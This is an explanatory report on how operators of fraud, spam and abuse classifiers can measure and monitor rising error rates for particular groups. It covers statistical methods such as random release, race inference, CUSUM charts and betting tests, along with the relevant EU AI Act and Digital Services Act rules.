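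Reviewing only flagged cases takes less work. In the earlier example of 10,000 bank applications, reviewers who checked all 555 flags would find that 495 were wrong, but they would learn nothing about the 40 frauds the system missed. They could still estimate the false positive rate by dividing 495 by 10,000, which gives 4.95%, close to the true 5%. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a false positive rate for LinkedIn's models this way, with every member of a group in the denominator. The shortcut fails when groups differ greatly in how common harmful cases are. If a system wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases in each of two groups, but 2% of one group's cases and 30% of the other's are harmful, the shortcut gives 9.8% and 7.0%.

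Appeals can prove that mistakes happened, but not how many. If a bank wrongly blocks 500 people in each of two groups, and 40% of one group and 10% of the other appeal, the bank will see 200 mistakes in one group and 50 in the other. People may not appeal because they don't know how, don't expect to win or never learn of the decision. If a group's members give up on appealing, their appeals could even fall while the mistakes against them rise.

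All these methods also depend on reviewers judging cases correctly, but annotators often misjudge dialect. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that assuming labels are reliable is a significant assumption, which is one reason they tested Perspective partly on artificial sentences.

### Letting some blocked cases through

Reviewers often can't tell whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, because the evidence would have come later, when the cardholder disputed the charge. An operator can get that evidence by letting through a random share of the payments it would otherwise block. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how the payments company Stripe does this.

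In Manapat's example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold of 50. The company lets a random 5% of these through and waits about two months for disputes.

| | Honest | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted normally | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Released at random | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimate for all payments above the threshold | 20,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment stands for 20, so the estimates in the last row are 20 times the counts above them. The false positive rate is 20,000 out of 910,000, or 2.2%, and the false negative rate is 10,000 out of 90,000, or 11%. For a group that makes a tenth of the payments and has the same rates, the company would release only about 100 honest payments, and the estimated false positive rate would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

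Released payments can also keep an operator from blaming adversaries for changes that its own selective labels caused. Manapat describes a fraud model that did much worse in testing when Stripe retrained it on data from a year later. The earlier model had blocked many payments, so the new data no longer represented what would have happened without it. Manapat says that this, rather than adaptation by fraudsters, explains such a large drop. Stripe also trains new models on the released payments, with the same weights, which counteracts the problem that Valdrighi and colleagues describe in lenders that learn only from accepted applicants.

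A company that releases payments at random knowingly allows fraud. In the example, 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments are fraudulent. According to Manapat, merchants normally bear the loss when a cardholder disputes a charge, so the company should presumably compensate them. Random release could also encourage repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of release, a fraudster who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of getting through at least once. Manapat recommends making one decision for a whole payment session, mainly because the estimates require independent cases. This would also limit the benefit of trying again.

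To save money, a company can release more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Manapat gives the hypothetical example of a risk team that allows $10,000 a month for losses from released payments. A payment that had a one-in-10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments in the estimates, and Stripe found that one such payment entering or leaving its 90-day window could change them sharply.

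This design is weak at detecting harm that builds up. After several rounds of learning from its own blocks, a model may give very high scores to honest people who resemble those it blocked before, and this design almost never releases people with such scores. An operator worried about a particular group could set a minimum release rate for high scores, but this would let more fraud through.

### Estimating who belongs to a group

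A bank normally knows its customers' ages, but few platforms know their users' race. LinkedIn has a voluntary survey, and Osoba and colleagues report that about 6% of its American members have given their race or ethnicity. The people who answer may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of the bias right, but the size of the bias was difficult to estimate.

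The usual alternative is to infer race from surname and address. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two census figures. For each racial group r,

P(r | surname, area) is proportional to P(r | surname) × P(area | r).

Suppose everyone is either Black or white, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black. If 0.05% of all Black people and 0.01% of all white people live in a particular area, the probability that a resident with that surname is Black is (0.4 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.01), or 77%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group, an assumption that fails when relatives live near each other.

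An auditor can use these probabilities to assign each person to a single group, often the most likely one, or can weight by them, counting the person above as 77% Black and 23% white. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) show in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that both methods can give the wrong gap. Using American mortgage applications, they found that assigning people to single groups generally overstated the gap in approval rates, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off used to assign them, while weighting by probability tended to understate it.

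One of their invented examples shows why the gap is overstated. A lender approves everybody in a rich neighbourhood, which is 70% group A, and nobody in an equally large poor neighbourhood, which is 70% group B. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group gets rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

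Weighting gives the correct 40 points here, because race makes no difference within a neighbourhood. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues prove that with enough data

error in a group's estimated rate = −(average covariance of membership and outcome among people with the same proxy) / (group's share of the population).

A proxy is information used to infer group membership, such as an address. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) finds that weighting gives a biased result when decisions depend on race in ways that the proxy can't explain.

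This could seriously distort a comparison between versions of a model. The table below uses the same two neighbourhoods with invented error rates. The true gap in wrongful flags is 4 points for both versions.

| Honest people wrongly flagged | True gap | Gap with single labels | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: 2% of A and 6% of B in both neighbourhoods | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Version 2: nobody in the rich neighbourhood, 10% in the poor one | 4.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

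Both methods would report a sixfold increase in the gap, although the true gap hasn't changed and group B is only slightly worse off, with 7% of its honest members flagged instead of 6%. The methods report an increase because the second version's errors follow neighbourhood. This bias doesn't cancel out when an auditor compares versions, as a constant bias would, because it depends on how each version makes its mistakes. The same problem could arise when dialect is inferred from vocabulary, if a version's errors follow vocabulary too.

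Using inferred race instead of self-reported race can overstate or understate a gap between groups. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race when registering, to average car-insurance premiums for their postal area, age and gender. A version of BISG that also uses first names classified 32% of the Black voters as white. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters when the study used reported race, and $3.42 higher when it used inferred race. The gap between Asian and white voters was $2.04 with reported race and $1.77 with inferred race.

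Xin and colleagues explain that misclassification mixes the groups, which by itself shrinks the gaps. In their data, it would have reduced the Black–white gap to $1.71. But the inference errors also varied by area and were related to premiums, which raised the estimate above the true figure. Since everyone of the same age and gender in an area had the same premium, the data resemble Chen and colleagues' neighbourhood example and can't show what happens when a company treats neighbours of different races differently.

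When race isn't recorded, one option is to report a range of estimates. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the American tax authority audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it selects returns without knowing race. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the team checked its predictions of race against North Carolina voter records. The range covers all audits, some of which were surely justified, so it doesn't measure the disparity in wrongful audits. But even its lower end shows a large disparity in audit rates, so the uncertainty about race doesn't undermine the main finding.

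### Privacy, and slices that need no personal data

Collecting or inferring race creates risks. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone could re-identify individuals from group results, or reuse the data to discriminate. They add that such harm falls hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect, and that the risk grows as more data is held and as it is kept longer. Yee and colleagues object that inferring people's identities can stereotype them and treat social categories as facts of nature. Neither team concludes that companies should never use such data, since some biases would stay hidden without it.

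LinkedIn's system reduces the privacy risk by dividing information between two teams, so that nobody sees a named member's race alongside the model's results. One team estimates each member's racial probabilities, after randomly changing about 5% of the volunteered answers. The other holds the results of the model under test. The teams encrypt their data, match the records and delete the member identifiers. They then calculate weighted averages on the encrypted results and decrypt only the figures for whole groups.

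But encryption doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and LinkedIn's averages use the same weighting that tends to understate gaps. In one test, the quality of recommendations didn't differ significantly between racial groups. Yet every group's score was less than 80% of the figure for the full test population, probably because the system has to exclude members outside the United States and in some states with stricter privacy laws. A trusted third party could instead hold the demographic data and run the tests, an option Xin and colleagues draw from British government work.

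Keyword slices require no personal data. An auditor compares errors on posts that contain a certain word with errors on all other posts. If the auditor chooses the words in advance, the audit covers only groups the auditor thinks of, so Yee and colleagues took their words from Twitter's past mistakes. Some words will end up on such a list by chance, so the team checked them by measuring their error rates again on newer tweets.

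A word can also have several meanings, so a slice for "black" would include posts about black cars. To address this, Borkan and colleagues had people read 450,000 comments and mark which identities each one referred to. This costs more than searching for words, but it also catches references that don't use an expected word.

Neither method identifies who wrote a post. Slices based on communities, such as a forum, a language or Wikipedia's unregistered editors, come closer to doing so. Slices seem the better choice for routine checks on every release because they take little work and don't intrude on anyone. Volunteered or inferred identities are more useful for occasional audits to check whether a problem with certain words is also a problem for certain people.

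### The gap that luck creates

Suppose a system wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless cases in each of ten groups, and an auditor tests 100 harmless cases per group. The typical sampling error in one group's measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. On average, the highest and lowest of the ten measured rates will differ by chance by about 3.1 times that error, or 9.2 points, even though the true rates are identical.

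Sabadin and colleagues simulated this for different numbers of groups, always with a true error rate of 10%. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst groups.

| Cases per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Adding groups makes the problem worse, and quadrupling the number of cases only halves it. Luck can also make a useless remedy look effective. If an operator adjusts its model to help the group that did worst, that group will often do better in the next test simply because its bad luck didn't repeat.

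The bootstrap, a common way to express uncertainty, draws new samples at random from the data and recalculates the gap each time. It works badly when the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. That difference can't be negative, so in the simulations the bootstrap's 95% intervals never included zero, even when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the intervals included the true gap only 64% to 76% of the time.

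Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The auditor pools the outcomes from all groups, randomly reassigns them to groups of the same sizes, and calculates the gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a gap to expect under equal treatment. The auditor then reports the observed gap, the expected gap, and how often the shuffled gap was at least as large as the observed one. Cases from the same author or sentence template have to stay together during the shuffling because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

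In tests of the larger Qwen3Guard model, the gap in wrongful flags across eleven languages was 11.2 points, slightly below the 11.6 expected by chance. The gap in missed implicit hate was 68.6 points, far above the 23.5 expected by chance. An auditor who looked only at the observed gaps would have reported both as disparities, but the evidence supports only the one in missed implicit hate.

Another approach, used by Yee and colleagues, is to measure the typical spread across all groups and subtract the part due to sampling noise. Their measure barely changed after their update, so the narrower difference between Twitter's best and worst words may have been partly due to chance.

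LinkedIn treats a disparity as established only if the groups' confidence intervals don't all overlap. This rule can miss real differences. For example, error rates of 2.0% and 2.5%, each with a margin of 0.3 points, have overlapping intervals, but they differ by 0.5 points with a margin of about 0.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### The same words in harmful and harmless use

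Paired tests such as HateCheck need neither outcome labels nor personal identities, because their sentences are written for the test with known correct answers. HateCheck, for example, pairs a harmless sentence about fighting for queer rights with a hateful one, "That's only natural for a queer like you." A filter that reacts only to the word "queer" treats both sentences alike, so it gets exactly one right. Lowering its threshold might make it flag both, and raising it might make it clear both, but neither would help it tell them apart.

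Sabadin and colleagues use this idea to measure how well a system distinguishes hate, separately from the threshold at which it acts. They score how well it ranks implicit hate above similar harmless text. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful, so a flawed test may explain those three.

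The comparison used two sets of sentences rather than closely matched pairs, so differences in wording could have affected the result. HateCheck has also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on it, which would inflate their scores.

Some distinctions don't appear in a message's words. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from a stranger grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public test set with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, so an auditor of a scam filter would have to write them.

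Testing both harmful and harmless cases matters because a system that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. The keyword list that matched no Hindi in Latin script was an extreme example, but an ordinary classifier's false positive rate can also mislead. The open toxicity classifier in the same tests gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese.

| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ranking ability (0.5 is chance) |
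|---|---|---|---|
| French | 41.9% | 54.3% | 0.53 |
| Portuguese | 57.8% | 24.6% | 0.62 |

French speakers get fewer wrongful flags mainly because the classifier gives their sentences lower scores, whether or not they are hateful. It misses more than half of the implicit hate in French and can barely tell hate from harmless speech in that language. Comparing only wrongful flags would therefore make it seem to treat French speakers better. If an operator responded by raising the threshold for Portuguese, the two languages would look more equal, but Portuguese speakers would be exposed to more abuse.

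## How could monitoring catch a slow rise in one group's errors?

Once an operator can measure a group's false positive rate, it has to decide what to compare each new figure with. Comparing each release with the one before is a poor way to catch harm that builds up in small steps, though engineers usually do it because they want to know what their latest change did.

### Why the last release is the wrong yardstick

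In the earlier invented example, the smaller group's false positive rate rises from 1.00% to 2.65% over 20 releases. Suppose an auditor wants a test with 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference four times out of five, and 5% significance, meaning that it reports a difference one time in twenty when there is none. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, measured on separate samples, the auditor needs about

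n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

harmless cases in each sample. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences require enormous samples.

| Release compared with the start | False positive rates | Harmless cases needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% and 1.05% | 640,000 |
| 5 | 1.00% and 1.28% | 23,000 |
| 10 | 1.00% and 1.63% | 5,100 |
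| 15 | 1.00% and 2.08% | 2,000 |
| 20 | 1.00% and 2.65% | 1,000 |

Comparing release 20 with release 19 would still take about 250,000 cases in each sample. With samples of 10,000, an auditor has about a 6% chance of detecting the first step, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm. An auditor who compares each release with the start, using samples of the same size, has a better than 80% chance of detecting the rise at release 8.

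Running two versions on the same cases reduces the sample needed, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison. If a new version flags an extra 0.10% of harmless cases and clears 0.05% that the old one flagged, the auditor needs about 47,000 cases instead of 640,000. But more data won't help if the operator accepts any rise of up to 0.1 points per release, because it will then approve a rise of 0.05 points every time.

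Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep". If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for medical software that its maker keeps updating. One simple rule compares each update with the version now in use, and another compares it with the first approved version. Neither rule guarantees a limit on bad approvals, and accuracy regularly crept downward in simulations of rules without such a guarantee.

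Comparing each update with a fixed first version isn't enough by itself, partly because repeated testing gives bad updates more chances to pass. If a developer submits 20 unacceptable updates and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The first version can also become too easy to match as later versions improve. If retraining cuts a group's false positive rate from 1% to 0.6%, a later version could raise it back to 1% without looking worse than the first. The policies that Feng and colleagues recommend compare candidates with earlier approved versions and limit bad approvals across the whole series of tests. In simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep without blocking many useful updates, although the simulations assumed that the patient population never changed.

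An operator should therefore compare every release with a fixed baseline, and preferably also with the best version so far. The baseline can be the original measurement, the original model, or both. Suppose the original model wrongly flagged 1% of a group's harmless posts at first, but slang has changed and it wrongly flags 2% of this year's. If the current model also wrongly flags 2% of this year's posts, retraining didn't cause the rise. But compared with the original measurement, the group's members face twice the risk they used to. Ceross and Zhu's method measures the effect of updating, but an operator also needs the original measurement to see whether people are worse off.

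### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from industrial quality control, adds up small departures from a baseline. After each release t, the operator calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + gap − baseline − slack).

The slack allows for minor variation, and the chart raises an alarm when S goes above a set limit. In the table, the baseline gap between two groups' false positive rates is 0.5 percentage points, the slack is 0.1 and the limit is 0.5. The gap grows by 0.05 points per release.

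| Release | Gap | Gap − baseline − slack | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.75 (alarm) |

The chart raises an alarm at the seventh release. A rule that allows the gap to grow by 0.1 points per release would never raise one. The chart also responds immediately to a sudden jump of more than 0.6 points above the baseline. But it never responds to a gap that rises to 0.6 points and stays there, because the slack absorbs the whole increase.

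*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) judges a monitor by two measures. The false-alarm rate is how often it signals a change when nothing has changed. The detection delay is how long it takes to signal a real change. In the table, this delay is seven releases. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

Real measurements also contain random error. If the operator tests 10,000 harmless cases from each group per release, chance alone would trigger an alarm on the chart in the table about once every 300 releases. With 2,000 cases from each group, it would do so about once every 12 releases, so the operator would need a higher limit and would have to wait longer to detect a real rise.

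### How well have such monitors worked?

In *KAISEN* (2026), Roy, Girmachew and Chavan tested a CUSUM monitor on synthetic patients. They simulated 16 diseases in each of three separately generated populations, for a total of 48 runs. In each run, the monitor tracked the difference in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. Halfway through, the researchers began making the model miss more cases in the second group. They tested alarm limits set at different multiples of the random variation in the baseline period.

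| Alarm limit (multiple of baseline variation) | Changes detected | Average delay (windows of 1,200 patients) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 59 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 |

The totals don't show how much the three populations differed. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one population, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another, which had the highest alarm limit because its baseline varied most. Roy and colleagues conclude that an operator who tunes a limit on one population can't assume it will work on another. Bank customers in another country, or users who write in another language, could need their own limits.

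The changes in this test were also far larger than those in the invented example. The middle limit averaged 31 percentage points of accumulated excess. Without random error, a lasting rise of 1.65 points, the total over the 20 releases, would take 27 windows, or about 32,000 patients, to reach that limit.

Kundu and colleagues tested a monitor that tracked a breast cancer model's overall sensitivity in batches of 1,000 mammograms. After 100 batches, they greatly increased the share of images from a group in which the model found fewer of the suspicious cases, either Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients or patients aged 80 or over. In one scenario, the monitor detected the change with a delay of one batch and raised one false alarm. In the other, the delay was two batches and there were four false alarms. The simulation changed the mix of patients but kept each group's error rate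 the same, so it doesn't show that the monitor can detect rising errors within a group.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, monitored 21 pairings of a model with a subject area, such as lending or criminal justice. The models had been adjusted to make their rates of positive predictions more equal across groups, and a simulated shift then undid 60% of the adjustment's effect. The monitor used a fixed threshold of a 10-percentage-point gap rather than each model's own starting gap. It flagged nine pairings almost at once because the adjustment had never brought them under 10 points, flagged five during the shift, and never flagged the other seven.

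Six of those seven had gaps that stayed below 10 points, so the monitor worked as designed. In the seventh, the gap reached about 13 points but didn't stay above the standard long enough to trigger an alarm. But a fixed standard can hide a large relative change. In one of the health-care models, the gap grew from 1.3 points to about 6 without an alarm. A 10-point standard would be useless for a spam filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages.

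Commercial monitoring can also use samples that are too small. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that alerts customers when a measure of bias leaves an acceptable range. In a case study with a true gap of about 20 percentage points, the team set the sample size to 200 because that was often enough to raise the right alarm. But with a false positive rate of 1%, an operator would expect only two wrongful flags among 200 harmless cases, far too few to compare groups.

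None of these tests involved adversaries. Fraudsters who change tactics could alter the mix of cases and the reliability of labels just as the operator releases an urgent update. The published false-alarm rates and delays don't show how well a monitor would work under those conditions.

### Looking at the data every day

An ordinary significance test assumes that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. An auditor who repeats a 5% test as the dataset grows, stopping at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm within ten tests. Continuous monitoring involves this kind of repeated testing, which statisticians call "peeking".

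Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system treats two groups differently. For false positive rates, each round uses one harmless case from group A and one from group B:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (B flagged − A flagged)].

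"Flagged" is 1 if the system wrongly flagged the case and 0 otherwise. The gambler has to set the stake λ before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.4, wealth grows by 40% if the system flags only B's case, falls by 40% if it flags only A's, and otherwise stays the same. If the two false positive rates are equal, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. An auditor can therefore check after every pair and report a disparity as soon as wealth reaches 20.

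If the true rates are 1% for group A and 2.65% for group B, a constant stake of 0.4 reaches the threshold after about 800 pairs on average. An auditor wouldn't know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust it using the results so far. They also adapt the test to allow a small gap between the groups and to handle changes in the model or population. They report that the test handled retraining in experiments on credit, census and insurance data.

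The betting test's guarantee holds for as long as the test runs, whereas a CUSUM chart on noisy data will eventually give a false alarm. The chart may still be better for detecting a late change, because it returns to zero during quiet periods, while a gambler may have lost money before the gap opened. An operator could use the chart for routine warnings and the betting test for decisions that need strong evidence, such as withdrawing a model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops a related test for outside auditors, who query a system until they have enough evidence that its disparity is above or below a set tolerance. The test assumes a fixed model, so an auditor would have to start again after each release.

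### Groups that nobody thought to list

The monitors described so far track groups that someone chose in advance, but an update could harm a group nobody considered, such as older customers who recently moved and use a certain email provider. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftInspector, a program that searches for such groups. It lists every combination of recorded characteristics shared by at least 1% of the training cases. For each combination, it then compares the model's performance in the latest period with that in a fixed reference period.

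In a census dataset of 48,842 people, this produced 192,099 overlapping subgroups. The researchers changed the correct answers for part of a randomly chosen subgroup to test whether the program would raise an alarm. The program missed 14.6% of these changes, while DDM, a standard method that tracks only overall performance, missed 25.3%. The program gave false alarms in 1.6% of the runs without a change. Its advantage over DDM was greatest for small subgroups, whose errors barely affect the overall rate.

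Searching so many groups takes 192,099 tests, which at the usual 5% level would produce about 9,600 false alarms even if nothing had changed. DriftInspector avoids this by requiring a difference of five standard errors instead of about two. But an operator then needs more than four times as many cases to have the same 80% chance of detecting a given rise. The search is therefore best at finding large changes in unexpected groups. An operator worried about a slow rise for a known group should test that group separately, with a lower threshold.

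The program also needs correct labels, and it can find only groups defined by the recorded characteristics. It would miss speakers of a dialect unless the operator recorded some feature of their language. Giobergia and colleagues tested their method on changes in accuracy, but it can also track false positive rates.

### Ways a monitor can mislead

Correct labels often arrive late. Stripe waits about two months for cardholders to dispute payments. If an operator retrained daily and learned the outcomes 60 days later, the CUSUM alarm for release 7 would come on day 67. By then, a gap growing by 0.05 points per release would have risen from 0.85 points at release 7 to 3.85. Human reviewers can label posts much sooner, but an operator that depends on slow outcomes may have to release less often, or keep some customers on an older version until the results arrive.

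Monitors that work without labels could give an earlier warning. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest, divides them into equal bins, and compares the average scores in matching bins. If the average for one group's highest-scoring tenth moves towards the blocking threshold while the other group's does not, the operator can investigate before any outcomes are known. The operator still has to choose the groups and alert limits in advance.

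However, a change in a group's scores or flag rate doesn't show that its errors have changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that a group's flag rate can rise just because fraud in the group has become more common. A chart of flag rates could then raise an alarm even though honest applicants are just as likely to be flagged as before, so an operator should chart false positive rates wherever it can get labels.

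Label-free monitors can also miss real harm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually weakened the link between one feature and the outcome, and standard checks on the data gave no reliable alarm even though the classifier got much worse. *FMMO* (2026) reports a similar failure for explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Fairness deteriorated in one of its tests, but age wasn't among the five most important features before or after the change, so the explanations didn't reveal the deterioration.

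A frozen set of test cases has a different problem because it goes out of date. Harmless posts collected in 2019 don't contain the slang or coded spellings of 2026, so a model could classify all of them correctly and still flag many of today's harmless posts. Developers who keep testing against the same cases may also end up tuning the model to them. Feng and colleagues use only newly collected data in their tests. An operator can do the same by running the frozen model and the current one on fresh cases each time. An operator that replaces an old test set should score several releases on both sets, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

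If the system was unfair from the start, a frozen baseline treats the existing disparity as normal. The abuse classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the Davidson dataset had a gap of 37 points between dialects. A CUSUM chart with that gap as its baseline would raise no alarm unless the gap grew. Narla's fixed standard catches a large initial gap immediately but can miss a small one that multiplies. An operator needs both an alarm for growth above the baseline and a limit on the gap itself.

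Staff may stop responding if a monitor raises too many alarms. If each chart gives a false alarm about once every 300 releases, an operator that runs one for each of 20 groups would get a false alarm about every 15 releases, or two a month with daily retraining. The operator could raise the limits, collect more cases, or require a second sample to confirm each alarm before anyone acts. Setting the limits by how many false alarms are acceptable per year, as Roy and colleagues suggest in a more technical form, at least makes that choice explicit.

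### What should happen after an alarm

Nigenda and colleagues describe a simple setup where the monitor alerts the operator's staff, who decide what to do. If a data feed has broken, for example, restoring the previous deployment may be the quickest fix. When one group's errors have risen over several releases, retraining may be the cause. Many operators would respond to declining performance by retraining, but another round on the same kind of data could make the problem worse.

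A better first step is to check the labels and group data for mistakes, then run the frozen and current models on the same recent cases. If both wrongly flag more of the group than they used to, the cases have changed. If only the current model does, the updates caused the rise. The CUSUM chart helps narrow down which updates, because the rise probably began around the last time S was zero. In the worked example, that was at release 2, close to the true start.

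Returning to an older version stops the damage quickly but may let in attacks that the newer version was built to catch. Operators of spam and fraud systems may therefore prefer to keep the new version and have people review the cases that only it flags. In the earlier example, where the new version newly flagged 0.10% of harmless cases, reviewers would get about 1,000 extra cases for every million harmless ones from the group, plus any newly caught abuse. If the reviewers work quickly, most honest users avoid an automatic block while engineers look for the cause.

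The operator should also find the people whom the faulty versions flagged, restore their accounts or posts, and correct their records before the next training run. Otherwise the old mistakes can become training labels, as they did in Pombal and colleagues' simulation.

An alarm has little effect unless someone who receives it can hold back a release. In Ghosh and colleagues' design, the model's developers choose the groups, set the alert limits, receive the alerts and apply the remedy. They know the system best, but they may be under pressure to ship an update during a wave of fraud. Managers may also block monitoring, as in the Instagram case, where they reportedly told researchers who had found a racial disparity to stop looking for one.

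*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) treats auditing as a separate stage and proposes using language models to search past decisions for bias. This could make frequent audits cheaper, but the auditing model may make similar mistakes. The survey cites a 2025 study in which GPT-3.5 and another model trained on human feedback tended to label too much text as abusive. A person would still have to judge the findings and decide whether to act.

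In the approval scheme that Feng and colleagues study, a regulator agrees in advance to the tests that updates must pass. An update that fails or lacks enough evidence isn't released, without anyone having to argue against it. But gathering enough evidence for a small group could take months, which is too slow when fraudsters change tactics every week.

A workable compromise would be to require the evidence for routine releases but let emergency releases go ahead without it for a limited period. When that period ends, the old version returns unless the new one has passed. Someone outside the team that catches fraud or abuse should be able to refuse an extension. Restoring the old version shouldn't depend on appeals or user complaints alone, because adversaries could file false ones to get a weaker version back.

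## What must operators check and publish by law?

Two European Union laws are relevant to these systems. The AI Act regulates AI according to how risky its uses are, and one of its rules deals directly with feedback loops, but its strictest rules don't cover most spam filters, abuse detectors or bank fraud models. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated moderation, but it doesn't require them to break down errors by any grouping other than official language.

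### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or enter use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain. Pombal and colleagues simulated this kind of loop at a bank, where each model learned from its predecessor's wrongful blocks.

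It is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it separately and then release a new version. The phrase more naturally describes a model that updates itself, but the purpose of the rule suggests a broader reading, because wrong labels do the same damage either way. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 15, which could settle the question.

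Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist people who tamper with training data or craft inputs to fool the model. It does not specifically require developers to check whether these defences shift errors onto a particular group.

Article 72 also requires the provider, meaning the company or agency that develops the system, to monitor it after sale. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and check that it still meets the requirements. The article sets no baseline, testing frequency or list of groups. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance, including a template for monitoring plans, and could use it to ask for comparisons with a fixed baseline.

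Providers must also keep a technical file for ten years after the system goes on sale. The file must include relevant changes to the system and its accuracy for the specific groups on which it will be used, so a regulator might be able to reconstruct part of the system's history. But automatic logs must be kept for a minimum of six months, which could be too short to investigate a slow rise in errors for one group.

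A provider that plans its retraining in advance may avoid a new assessment for each version, because the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment. Such a plan resembles the pre-agreed tests for medical software that Feng and colleagues study. If the plan only requires comparing each version with the previous one, small losses for one group could still add up.

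### Which systems the rules reach

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, describe the Act's list of high-risk uses as exhaustive. The list doesn't include content moderation or spam filtering, and its entry for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

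| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Accuracy figures required by the DSA? |
|---|---|---|
| Social platform's abuse or spam filter | No | Yes |
| Bank's fraud detector | No | No |
| Credit score for personal loans | Yes | No |
| Tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud | Yes | No |
| Life or health insurance pricing with a built-in fraud check | Yes | No |

The fraud exception applies if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose, even if a lender later uses its output to judge creditworthiness. But a tool that flags benefit applications for investigation is high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment.

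The rules would therefore cover wrongly flagging an honest older person's benefit claim, but might not cover a bank wrongly blocking the same person. This distinction is hard to justify by the harm done, since the European Commission counts a bank account among essential private services. Lawmakers may have wanted to avoid slowing the response to fraudsters. General discrimination law still applies to the bank, but it doesn't normally require it to publish error rates.

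### Later dates and older systems

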